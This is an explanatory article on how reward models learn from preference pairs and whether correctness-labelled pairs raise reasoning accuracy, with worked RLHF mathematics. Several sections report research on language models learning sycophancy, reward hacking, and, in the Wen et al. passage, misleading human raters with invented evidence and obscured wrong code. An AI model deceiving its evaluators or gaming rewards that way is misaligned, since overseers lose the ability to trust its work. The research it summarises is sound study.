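# Preference data with correct and incorrect answers: whether and how it can raise reasoning accuracy through reward-model training

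## How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on comparisons between answers. People, or other models standing in for them, mark which of two answers to the same question is better. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score any answer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages that follow pretraining on large amounts of text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the preference stage as teaching mostly style. Whether comparisons can also make a model reason more accurately depends on what the labels record.

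A simple example is the question "A shirt costs 40 dollars after a 20 percent discount. What was the original price?" Answer A, in a warm and confident tone, adds 20 percent to 40 and gets 48. Answer B tersely gives 50, which is correct because the discount leaves 80 percent of the original price, and 40 is 80 percent of 50.

A hurried labeler may well choose A. Bista (2026) points out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that preference labels are judgments, not ground truth, and a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. From that choice, the reward model learns only that A's text should outscore B's on this question. The label doesn't separate A's warmth from its length or its faulty arithmetic, so training can raise the score of all three together.

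Now suppose the labeler chooses B, the correct answer. This label is better, but it still doesn't record why B won. B is also the shorter answer, so a reward model could fit this pair perfectly by preferring short answers. Distinguishing a preference for correctness from a preference for brevity requires other pairs, in which the correct answer is not the shorter one.

A preference pair is two answers to the same question, one marked chosen and the other rejected. It is a correctness pair if the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is incorrect. The two answers to the shirt question form a correctness pair only if B is marked chosen.

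### From sampled answers to a trained policy

RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, called the policy. The policy gives each possible answer with some probability. For example, if asked the shirt question 100 times, it might answer 48 in 60 of its replies and 50 in the other 40.

Researchers first sample several answers to each question from the policy, then have people compare them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set this pattern at OpenAI with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The comparison set covered 33,000 prompts.

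Third, Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model by removing a language model's last layer and training the rest to output one number for a prompt and an answer. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in the largest policy.

In the fourth step, the policy answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for this step, none of them with human labels. The labelers' knowledge of which answers are correct therefore reaches the policy only through the reward model's scores. If the labelers chose answers for being correct but the reward model learned to reward friendliness, no one corrects that error during this step.

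### The Bradley-Terry loss

The standard way to fit the scores comes from a statistical model of contests that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each competitor has a strength, and the chance that one beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. For two answers to a question x, with r for the reward model's score:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

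The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual winner:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the labeler chose B and the reward model scores A and B equally, the loss is 0.69. If B leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and little remains to correct. If A leads by 2, the loss is 2.13, and the training step makes a large change to raise B's score and lower A's. Had the labeler chosen A, the same numbers would apply with the letters swapped. The formula takes in only the two texts and the labeler's choice, so no term in it refers to 50.

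The scores therefore have no fixed zero. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, shows that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a question leaves every predicted preference unchanged. So if an answer to a question about shirts scores 3 and an answer to a question about trains scores 1, that is no reason to trust the shirt answer more. Lambert observes that the chosen answer is often just the better of those available, and that all of them may be wrong. If the policy had produced only the wrong answers 48 and 32, one of them would still have been chosen.

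If seven labelers in ten prefer A, the loss is lowest when σ of the score difference equals 0.7, which puts A ahead by about 0.85. The gap therefore reflects how consistently labelers prefer A, so a small advantage that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious error that most people miss. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves, without assuming that a true quality score lies behind the data, that minimising the loss recovers the preference probabilities encoded in the pairs whenever some set of scores can express them.

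Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the labelers' preferences. For example, if labelers usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can match all three preferences. Training then finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often. Whether or not an exact fit exists, the reward model is trained to match the labelers' choices, so it can't be relied on to correct their errors. But if the labels are changed so that choices follow correctness, the model can, under certain conditions, learn to estimate correctness.

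### What the policy does with the scores

One might expect the last step of RLHF to seek the highest score and nothing else. In practice it maximises a compromise:

expected reward − β × KL(new policy, old policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing to a single high-scoring reply.

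This objective has an exact solution. At the best policy, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can bring no gain, so the quantity r − β log(new/old) must come out the same for every answer. Rearranging gives:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; one divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one.

The policy in the earlier example gives 48 in 60 percent of its replies and 50 in the other 40 percent. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 and the other 0, and β is 0.5, the preferred answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(2), about 7.39, before the division. If the labels mark B as better, the weights are 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 for 50 and 0.6 for 48, so the new policy gives 50 in 83 percent of its replies. If they mark A as better, the same calculation shows that the new policy gives 48 in 92 percent.

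| Answer the labels favour | β | Replies saying 48 | Replies saying 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 60% | 40% |
| A | 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| B | 0.5 | 17% | 83% |
| B | 5 | 55% | 45% |
| B | 0.1 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The policy answers 50 only 83 percent of the time, even though the reward model always prefers 50, because going further would add more penalty than reward. Always answering 50 would give the full reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.46, for a total of 0.54. At 83 percent, the reward is 0.83 and the penalty is 0.20, for a total of 0.63. A smaller β weakens the penalty and lets the policy move further, as the bottom row of the table shows. It also makes the reward model's mistakes more harmful, because the policy would move just as strongly toward 48 if the reward model preferred that answer.

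The formula multiplies old probabilities, so an answer that the policy almost never gives stays rare. If the old policy had answered 50 once in a million replies, the same reward would have raised that to about seven in a million. All of this describes an ideal, because nobody can list every possible answer of a large language model. Zhao notes that practical training only approximates the optimum, by sampling answers and updating step by step.

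### DPO, best-of-N and RLVR

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues read the solution above backwards: if the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the policy. Up to a constant that depends only on the question, an answer's score equals β log(new probability / old probability). The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, which uses only differences, and what remains is a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

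loss = −log σ(β log[new(chosen) / old(chosen)] − β log[new(rejected) / old(rejected)])

The labels do the same work here as before. A pair that favours 48 teaches 48.

Best-of-N samples N answers, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. With four samples from the shirt policy, the chance that at least one answer is 50 is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent, so a reward model that scores B higher raises accuracy on this question from 40 percent to 87. A reward model that scores A higher selects 50 only when all four samples are 50, which happens less than 3 percent of the time. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares methods by how often their answers beat the old policy's at a given KL divergence from that policy. In its worked examples, best-of-N comes close to the highest achievable win rate.

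Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the learned score. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, introduced the name. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward, 10 in that work, if it is correct and nothing otherwise. For the shirt, the program would extract the final number and compare it with 50, so the answer's warmth would not affect the reward.

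For mathematics, code and logic, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used rules that check the final answer and its format. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had proved open to reward hacking in large training runs. Reward hacking means raising the score without raising the quality that the score was meant to measure. The case for a reward model therefore rests mainly on questions that no program can mark during training, or on choosing among answers when there is no answer key. In both uses the reward model scores answers whose correctness nobody has checked, and it helps only if its scores match correctness on those answers.

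### Three quantities called accuracy

Researchers use "accuracy" for at least three different things in this work, and a gain in one can easily be mistaken for a gain in another.

The reward model's accuracy on pairs is the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.4 percent for pairs judged by labelers whose choices were in the training data, and 69.6 percent for pairs judged by other labelers. Labelers in the first group agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so the reward model predicted their choices about as well as could reasonably be expected. However, this accuracy measures agreement with the labeler, so if the labeler picked A in the shirt pair, a reward model that ranks 48 above 50 is counted as right regardless of which answer is correct.

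Reasoning accuracy is the share of problems, typically in mathematics, logic or code, on which the policy reaches the correct result. The shirt question tests reasoning accuracy because it includes all the information needed to answer it.

The policy's factual accuracy is the share of its claims about the world that are true. For example, "Who founded the company that made the shirt?" is a factual question that can't be answered with arithmetic.

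The policy's two accuracies can move separately, and InstructGPT showed signs of this in 2022. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3, the model it started from. But Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall during RLHF on several public tests, including DROP, which asks for counting and arithmetic over a passage of text. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training greatly reduced those losses.

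The 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model shows the reverse pattern. RLVR raised its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems like the shirt question, from 84.3 to 87.6, and its score on the harder MATH set from 42.0 to 43.7. Its score went from 29.3 to 29.1 on PopQA, which tests recall of facts, and from 56.1 to 55.0 on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. These last two changes are too small to show a decline. The lack of a gain is unsurprising, because the checkers in that run scored mathematics and instruction following, and no reward depended on recalling a fact.

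## What ordinary preference labels reward

Most preference datasets record which of two answers an annotator preferred overall. Correctness affects that choice, but so do tone, length, format and agreement with the user. A reward model trained on these labels learns to reward all of these qualities, so reasoning accuracy improves only to the extent that correctness influenced the labels.

### Why the labels miss correctness

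One cause is the time it takes to check correctness. A rater can compare the tone of two answers in seconds but may need half an hour to check a calculation or trace a date. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how far raters agreed about different kinds of error, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The score was 0.94 for whether an answer refused the request, which is easy to see, and 0.64 for whether it contained a factual error.

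Preference labels also depend on the annotator's expertise. Someone who has never studied calculus can't check an integral, even with unlimited time, and will choose between two answers by how they look.

Instructions to choose the better answer overall, or the more helpful one, add to the problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. All three can follow the instructions faithfully and still label answers by different qualities.

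Many prompts, such as a request for a poem, have no right answer. With others, both responses give the right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that greetings and routine factual replies don't elicit a real preference, but raters must still choose. If both responses correctly name the capital of France, the label records either some other difference between them or no real preference.

This last problem affects many comparisons. If a policy answers a question correctly with probability p, two independent samples consist of one right and one wrong answer with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. The probability is 48 percent for the shirt policy, which is right 40 percent of the time, and 18 percent for a policy that is right 90 percent of the time. Even an infallible rater with an answer key would therefore, on average, be choosing between two right answers or two wrong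 ones in at least half of the comparisons. Whatever the rater bases those choices on also influences the reward model.

### What raters notice and what they overlook

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides to see what an overall score reflects. Most came from four language models, and the rest were human-written references. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and refusal. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

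A regression then predicted the overall score from the error marks. Refusal lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request also lowered it, but much less. The raters might have missed the factual errors, or seen them and not minded much, and the regression alone can't separate these explanations.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, hid those instructions from the raters, and collected judgments on 1,500 outputs. They also checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. Compared with those checks, crowdworkers found too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger in assertive text than in cautious text. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. This may be partly because better answers sound more confident, but the missed errors suggest that a confident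 tone also biased raters by making mistakes harder to see.

Raters do penalise falsehood in some settings. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) examined human comparisons of summaries that OpenAI had released. Invented facts were among the features raters liked least, along with excessive brevity and off-topic material. Errors may have counted for more there because raters who have the original text can check a summary against it.

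Labels can also reward agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, and a regression predicted the human choice from them. It predicted 71.3 percent of new pairs correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

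Sharma and colleagues also ran a harder test of the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 model, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive, each the best of 4,096 samples according to another reward model. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

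*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a more limited problem when it rechecked HH-RLHF and two other datasets with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference data therefore encourages agreement in some places but doesn't teach flattery throughout.

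### When polish outweighs correctness

Whether a small weight on correctness raises accuracy depends on the answers the policy produces. Suppose a reward model has learned from its labels to add 1.0 to an answer's score for polish and 0.5 for correctness. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters choose the polished answer 73 percent of the time when the two are equally correct, and the correct answer 62 percent of the time when the two are equally polished. They choose a plain correct answer over a polished wrong one only 38 percent of the time.

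Suppose the policy starts with four equally likely types of answer, one for each combination of polished or unpolished and correct or incorrect, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies each probability by exp(r/β), so polish contributes a factor of exp(2), or 7.39, and correctness a factor of exp(1), or 2.72.

| Type of answer | Reward | Factor | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | 1.5 | 20.09 | 25% | 64% |
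| Polished and wrong | 1.0 | 7.39 | 25% | 24% |
| Plain and correct | 0.5 | 2.72 | 25% | 9% |
| Plain and wrong | 0 | 1.00 | 25% | 3% |

Accuracy rises from 50 to 73 percent, while the share of polished answers rises from 50 to 88 percent. Both can rise because a quarter of the policy's initial answers were polished and correct.

Now suppose that half of the policy's answers are correct, and that the correct ones are always plain and the wrong ones always polished. The factors are 2.72 for the correct answers and 7.39 for the wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 50 to 27 percent. The reward model is the same as before, and only the policy's answers have changed. If a fifth of the correct answers and four fifths of the wrong ones are polished, accuracy stays roughly level. We therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether training on them will help.

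### Training against raters who can't check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how such training affects people's judgment. They used open models with about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

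For the reading task, they trained two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how their raters checked code. The reading answers were judged by 35 people recruited online, who had three minutes per answer, and the programs by 10 students, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

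| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The reading policy learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong choices. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote. Reduced rater effort doesn't explain the result, because the raters used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

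Wen and colleagues also ran the same training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. Since the training method could raise accuracy when the reward measured it, the earlier problem came from the reward.

### Fourteen datasets on one policy

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of existing datasets in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used DPO to train Tulu 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, separately on each of 14 preference datasets, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. They measured factuality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA. For reasoning, they averaged scores on GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. The table shows some of the results.

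| Training data | Pairs | MMLU | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 55.4 | 47.8 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 54.7 | 46.0 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| StackExchange votes | 500,000 | 55.7 | 46.8 | 67.4 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | 34,269 | 55.7 | 50.4 | 56.7 | 50.7 |
| PRM800K | 6,949 | 55.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 43.4 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 60,908 | 55.6 | 48.8 | 67.6 | 51.1 |
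| UltraFeedback, per-aspect scores | 60,908 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 |

MMLU scores stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 for all 14 datasets. The largest gains in truthfulness and instruction following were more than 8 points. A policy can improve on TruthfulQA by learning to avoid popular myths, whereas MMLU mostly requires knowing the answer. Ivison and colleagues concluded that the public datasets are better for improving chat abilities and style than for teaching new facts.

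Reasoning scores moved more than MMLU scores, but not by much. PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, contains model-written solutions to mathematics problems with human labels. Ivison and colleagues paired a correct with an incorrect solution to the same problem, making this the only dataset in the table that consists of correctness pairs. Training on fewer than 7,000 of these pairs raised reasoning from 47.8 to 49.7. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, reached 50.9 when the labels came from averaging separate scores for several qualities, and 48.8 when they came from one overall score. Chatbot Arena votes also did slightly better than PRM800K, with about five times as many pairs. Ordinary labels can therefore raise reasoning a little too. The results give little evidence of how far correctness pairs could raise it, because the PRM800K set was so small.

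Ivison and colleagues then trained separate reward models and used them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. They trained half of the reward models on UltraFeedback alone and half on a mix of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs. GSM8K accuracy before PPO training was 46.0 percent.

| Reward model | Training data | Score on RewardBench | Policy's GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
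| 13B | UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0% |
| 13B | Mix | 79.8 | 51.0% |
| 70B | UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0% |
| 70B | Mix | 73.9 | 51.5% |

RewardBench is a public test of how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. The mix raised the smaller reward model's score there by almost 19 points, yet the policy trained with that model did slightly worse on GSM8K. Using a larger reward model helped more, as going from 13 to 70 billion parameters with UltraFeedback added 5 points on GSM8K. PRM800K made up less than 3 percent of the pairs in the mix, which also included a large amount of noisier forum data. This makes the result a poor test of correctness pairs, but it suggests that adding a few of them to a large general dataset can't be relied on to improve mathematics.

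Part of the gain may be unrelated to judging correctness. Policies trained with PPO were much more likely than those trained with DPO to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that this habit may explain the improvement. Rewarding detailed answers could encourage the habit even if no label recorded whether the result was right. The training questions also mattered. When they came from GSM8K's own training set, the best policy reached 62 percent with a 70B reward model.

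### Auditing an existing dataset

Checking a sample by hand shows directly whether a dataset favours correct answers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sampled pairs have questions with checkable answers, and 100 of those 300 contain one right and one wrong answer. If raters chose the right answer in 65 of the 100, then 65 pairs in the sample favour the right answer, 35 favour the wrong one, and the other 900 show no preference between right and wrong. It also helps to split the 100 pairs by whether the right answer was the longer one. If raters chose the right answer 80 percent of the time when it was longer but only 45 percent when it was shorter, a preference for length probably accounts for much of the apparent preference for correctness.

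Automatic methods can cover far more pairs. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit that measures which traits a dataset's labels favour, found that votes from general arena data don't appear to reward politeness, while labels in two other human datasets do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that style features were spread unevenly between chosen and rejected answers in the training data of widely used reward models. Training can magnify even a slight imbalance of this kind.

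Another option is to score each pair with a separate reward model and check whether its ranking matches the label. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) did this and found that GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback often conflicted with the reward model's ranking. Pairs with such conflicts are worth checking, but the conflict doesn't show whether the label or the ranking is wrong, since the reward model was also trained on preferences.

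*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on many popular preference datasets and tested them on correctness pairs. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes agreed with human preferences on 69.4 percent of test pairs but ranked the correct answer higher on only 60.3 percent of correctness pairs, where guessing would give 50. With UltraFeedback, the figures were 64.4 and 61.8 percent. These labels carry some information about correctness, but less than the models' accuracy on human preferences might suggest.

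### What forum votes can teach

Some evidence is more favourable to ordinary preferences. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. In each pair, the chosen answer had more net votes.

With more preference data, reward models of all the tested sizes became steadily better at detecting deliberate flaws, such as inserted factual errors or well-written answers that missed the question. On tests with definite answers in mathematics, code and general knowledge, the smallest model improved on none, a 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently. On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no steady gain at any size.

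A model learned to favor longer answers first, which helps explain this. Early in training it already ranked 82 percent of pairs correctly when voters had chosen the longer answer, but only 57 percent when they had chosen the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly level while the second kept rising. At first the models relied on length more than the human voters did, but that reliance weakened with more data and larger models. To rank pairs in which the better answer was shorter, the models had to learn to use something other than length.

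The source of the votes also mattered. Training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from a single forum gave 62.1 percent accuracy on correctness pairs for StackExchange, 59.4 percent for Reddit and 57.7 percent for Quora. Many StackExchange questions are technical, and voters may have tried the answers. But Wang and colleagues mainly tested reward models and general chat quality, so their results don't establish that a policy trained this way would reason more accurately. Ivison and colleagues found that training a 13-billion-parameter policy on 500,000 StackExchange pairs lowered its reasoning score by a point.

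*Beyond Correctness* (2025) goes further and suggests that current preference training mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors. For the paper, researchers at ByteDance and the research group M-A-P collected 1,800 pairs of creative writing, matched for correctness, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models chose the human favourite only 52.7 percent of the time. The low score fits the paper's explanation, but the matching also removed length as a clue, so the score doesn't show whether reward models normally depend on errors, length or both.

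### Labels as extension, evidence or authority

How good a label is depends on what it is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the evidence model, raters provide information about something the designers want to know, either a fact or what a community believes. In the authority model, raters have a right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

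Each purpose calls for different raters. Extension requires people who judge as the designers would, and authority requires a representative sample. For factual accuracy, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine, Coyne recommends treating labels as evidence and choosing raters for their knowledge. Asking raters which answer is better overall leaves the purpose unclear, so one may report a fact while another expresses a taste. Coyne therefore proposes labelling each quality separately. UltraFeedback's per-aspect labels led to a better reasoning score, which is consistent with that advice, although the labels were still averaged into one number.

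When labels are evidence about a fact, Condorcet's jury theorem supports taking a majority vote if raters err independently and each is right more often than not. The raters in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues didn't always meet the second condition. After the policy was trained on judgments of arguments, they misjudged 58.5 percent of its answers. If five independent raters each had that error rate on a question, their majority would be right only about 34 percent of the time, less often than a single rater. More votes help only when raters have enough time, knowledge or tools to be right more often than not.

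## What correctness pairs can teach, and under what conditions

If a dataset consists entirely of correctness pairs labeled with a reliable answer key, then under a few assumptions, Bradley-Terry training on it teaches the reward model the log-odds that an answer is correct, up to a constant for each question. That is close to what one wants from a reward model, but the constant matters for some uses, and the assumptions fail in some common cases.

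### From a chance of being right to a score

Let p be the probability that an answer is correct, given the evidence the reward model can extract from the question and the answer. This probability varies by model. For the answer 50 to the shirt question, p might be 0.99 for a model that can follow the arithmetic and 0.55 for one that detects only length.

Take two answers to one question, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and assume that the correctness of one gives no information about the other. Answer 1 alone is correct with probability p₁(1 − p₂), and answer 2 alone with probability p₂(1 − p₁). A correctness pair contains exactly one correct answer, so the chance that it is answer 1 is:

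p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

Dividing the top and bottom by p₁(1 − p₂) gives:

1 / (1 + e^(−(logit p₁ − logit p₂))) = σ(logit p₁ − logit p₂)

Here logit p is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The Bradley-Terry formula has the same form, but with reward scores in place of log-odds. The loss is therefore lowest when each score equals logit p + c, where c can be any number that depends only on the question.

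With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.2, the products p₁(1 − p₂) and p₂(1 − p₁) are 0.72 and 0.02, and the first divided by their sum is 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973. The log-odds of p₁ and p₂ are 2.20 and −1.39, which differ by 3.58, and σ(3.58) is also 0.973.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits the derivation to Andrich, who in 1978 started from a model of exams in which a candidate's chance of passing depends on ability minus the difficulty of the test. If exactly one of two candidates passed, the difficulty cancels, and the probability that it was a given candidate depends only on their two abilities. If we treat answers as the candidates and the question as the test, the question's difficulty cancels in the same way.

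The result assumes correct labels and enough pairs to reach the lowest loss. Most answers appear in only one comparison, so the reward model has to generalise from features that many answers share. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that the learned scores approach the true ones, up to a constant, if there are enough comparisons and the true reward varies smoothly with those features.

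Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The shirt has only one original price, so 48 and 50 can't both be right. When two answers exclude each other, the chance that answer 1 is the correct one in the pair becomes p₁ / (p₁ + p₂), and the reward model learns log p instead of the log-odds. For p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.2, the chance is 0.75, compared with 0.86 under independence. The gap between the scores changes, but the answer more likely to be correct still scores higher.

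### What the missing constant costs

A score difference of 3.58 fits very different situations.

| p₁ | p₂ | Chance that answer 1 is the correct one, if exactly one is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.97 |

In the top row both answers are probably right, and in the bottom row both are probably wrong. The reward model learns the same difference in each case, so its scores can't show that both answers are wrong, and a system can't use a fixed score as the threshold for declining to answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that such uses need a further calibration step to convert scores into probabilities.

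Changing the loss function wouldn't solve the problem, because the information is missing from the data. Every question contributes one right and one wrong answer, whether the policy solves it almost always or almost never. One way to restore the constant is to add labels for questions on which the answers were all wrong or all right. Another is to pair a right answer to one question with a wrong answer to a different question. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to keep comparisons within one question, and comparisons across questions put the scores on a common scale. But the reward model could then fit some pairs just by recognising which question is easier.

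Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, measured how often best-of-N, lacking a threshold, accepted the best of several answers when even that one fell below a minimum standard. Such failures more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. To supply a threshold, they let annotators reject all the answers on offer. A score then estimates the log-odds that an annotator would take the answer rather than reject everything, so zero marks the threshold. A system that used this threshold to stop or abstain had 70 percent fewer failures. The experiments were on the sentiment of film reviews, so the figures may not carry over to reasoning, but an annotator with an answer key could mark "none of these is right" in the same way.

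The missing constant does much less harm in reinforcement learning that compares answers to the same question. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. As *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out, adding the same constant to every score in the group changes nothing. The constant also cancels out of the KL-penalised optimum, because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor. Best-of-N is unaffected too, provided it always returns an answer.

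GRPO doesn't cancel a reward model's mistaken preference between two answers to the same prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, give the example of a reward model that favours a warm tone when the prompt mentions one group of people and a direct list when it mentions another. GRPO removes any bonus that every answer to one of the prompts receives, but it still teaches the policy to answer the two prompts differently.

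GRPO also has trouble with groups in which every answer is wrong. A checker gives all of them the same reward, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the policy then gets no update. A learned reward model will nearly always give them slightly different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Wrong answers that score between 1.00 and 1.02 change the policy as much as wrong answers spread in the same proportions between 1 and 3. Training therefore pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring wrong answers.

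### When the order of the answers is enough

A reward model only has to rank two answers correctly to pick the better one. Sun and colleagues develop this into a goal they call order consistency, which means that the learned reward should rank any two answers as the true reward would, even if the gaps between scores differ. Log-odds and log-probabilities both meet this goal within a question because they rise with p. An ordinary classifier can also meet it by learning to predict, for each answer separately, whether annotators preferred it.

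We can't observe the true order of answers directly, only annotators' labels. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the true gap between answers is larger. They then prove that if annotators are nearly always right on most pairs, a reward model that agrees with almost all the labels also agrees with almost all of the true order. That accuracy is hard to reach for general preferences, but a good answer key could provide it in arithmetic.

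*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N, but that in RLHF it can do worse than a less accurate one. The KL formula shows one way the size of the scores matters. With β at 0.5, a score of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones took the shirt policy from 40 to 83 percent accuracy. If right answers score 0.01 instead, the ranking is still perfect, but accuracy rises only to 40.5 percent.

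### What a perfect reward does to accuracy

Suppose the reward model gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, and the policy answers a question correctly with probability a. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which *Beyond Normalization* (2026) sets out for rewards of this kind, then gives:

new accuracy = a × e^(1/β) / (a × e^(1/β) + 1 − a)

The odds of a correct answer are multiplied by e^(1/β), which is 7.39 when β is 0.5.

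| Accuracy before | Accuracy after, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 |

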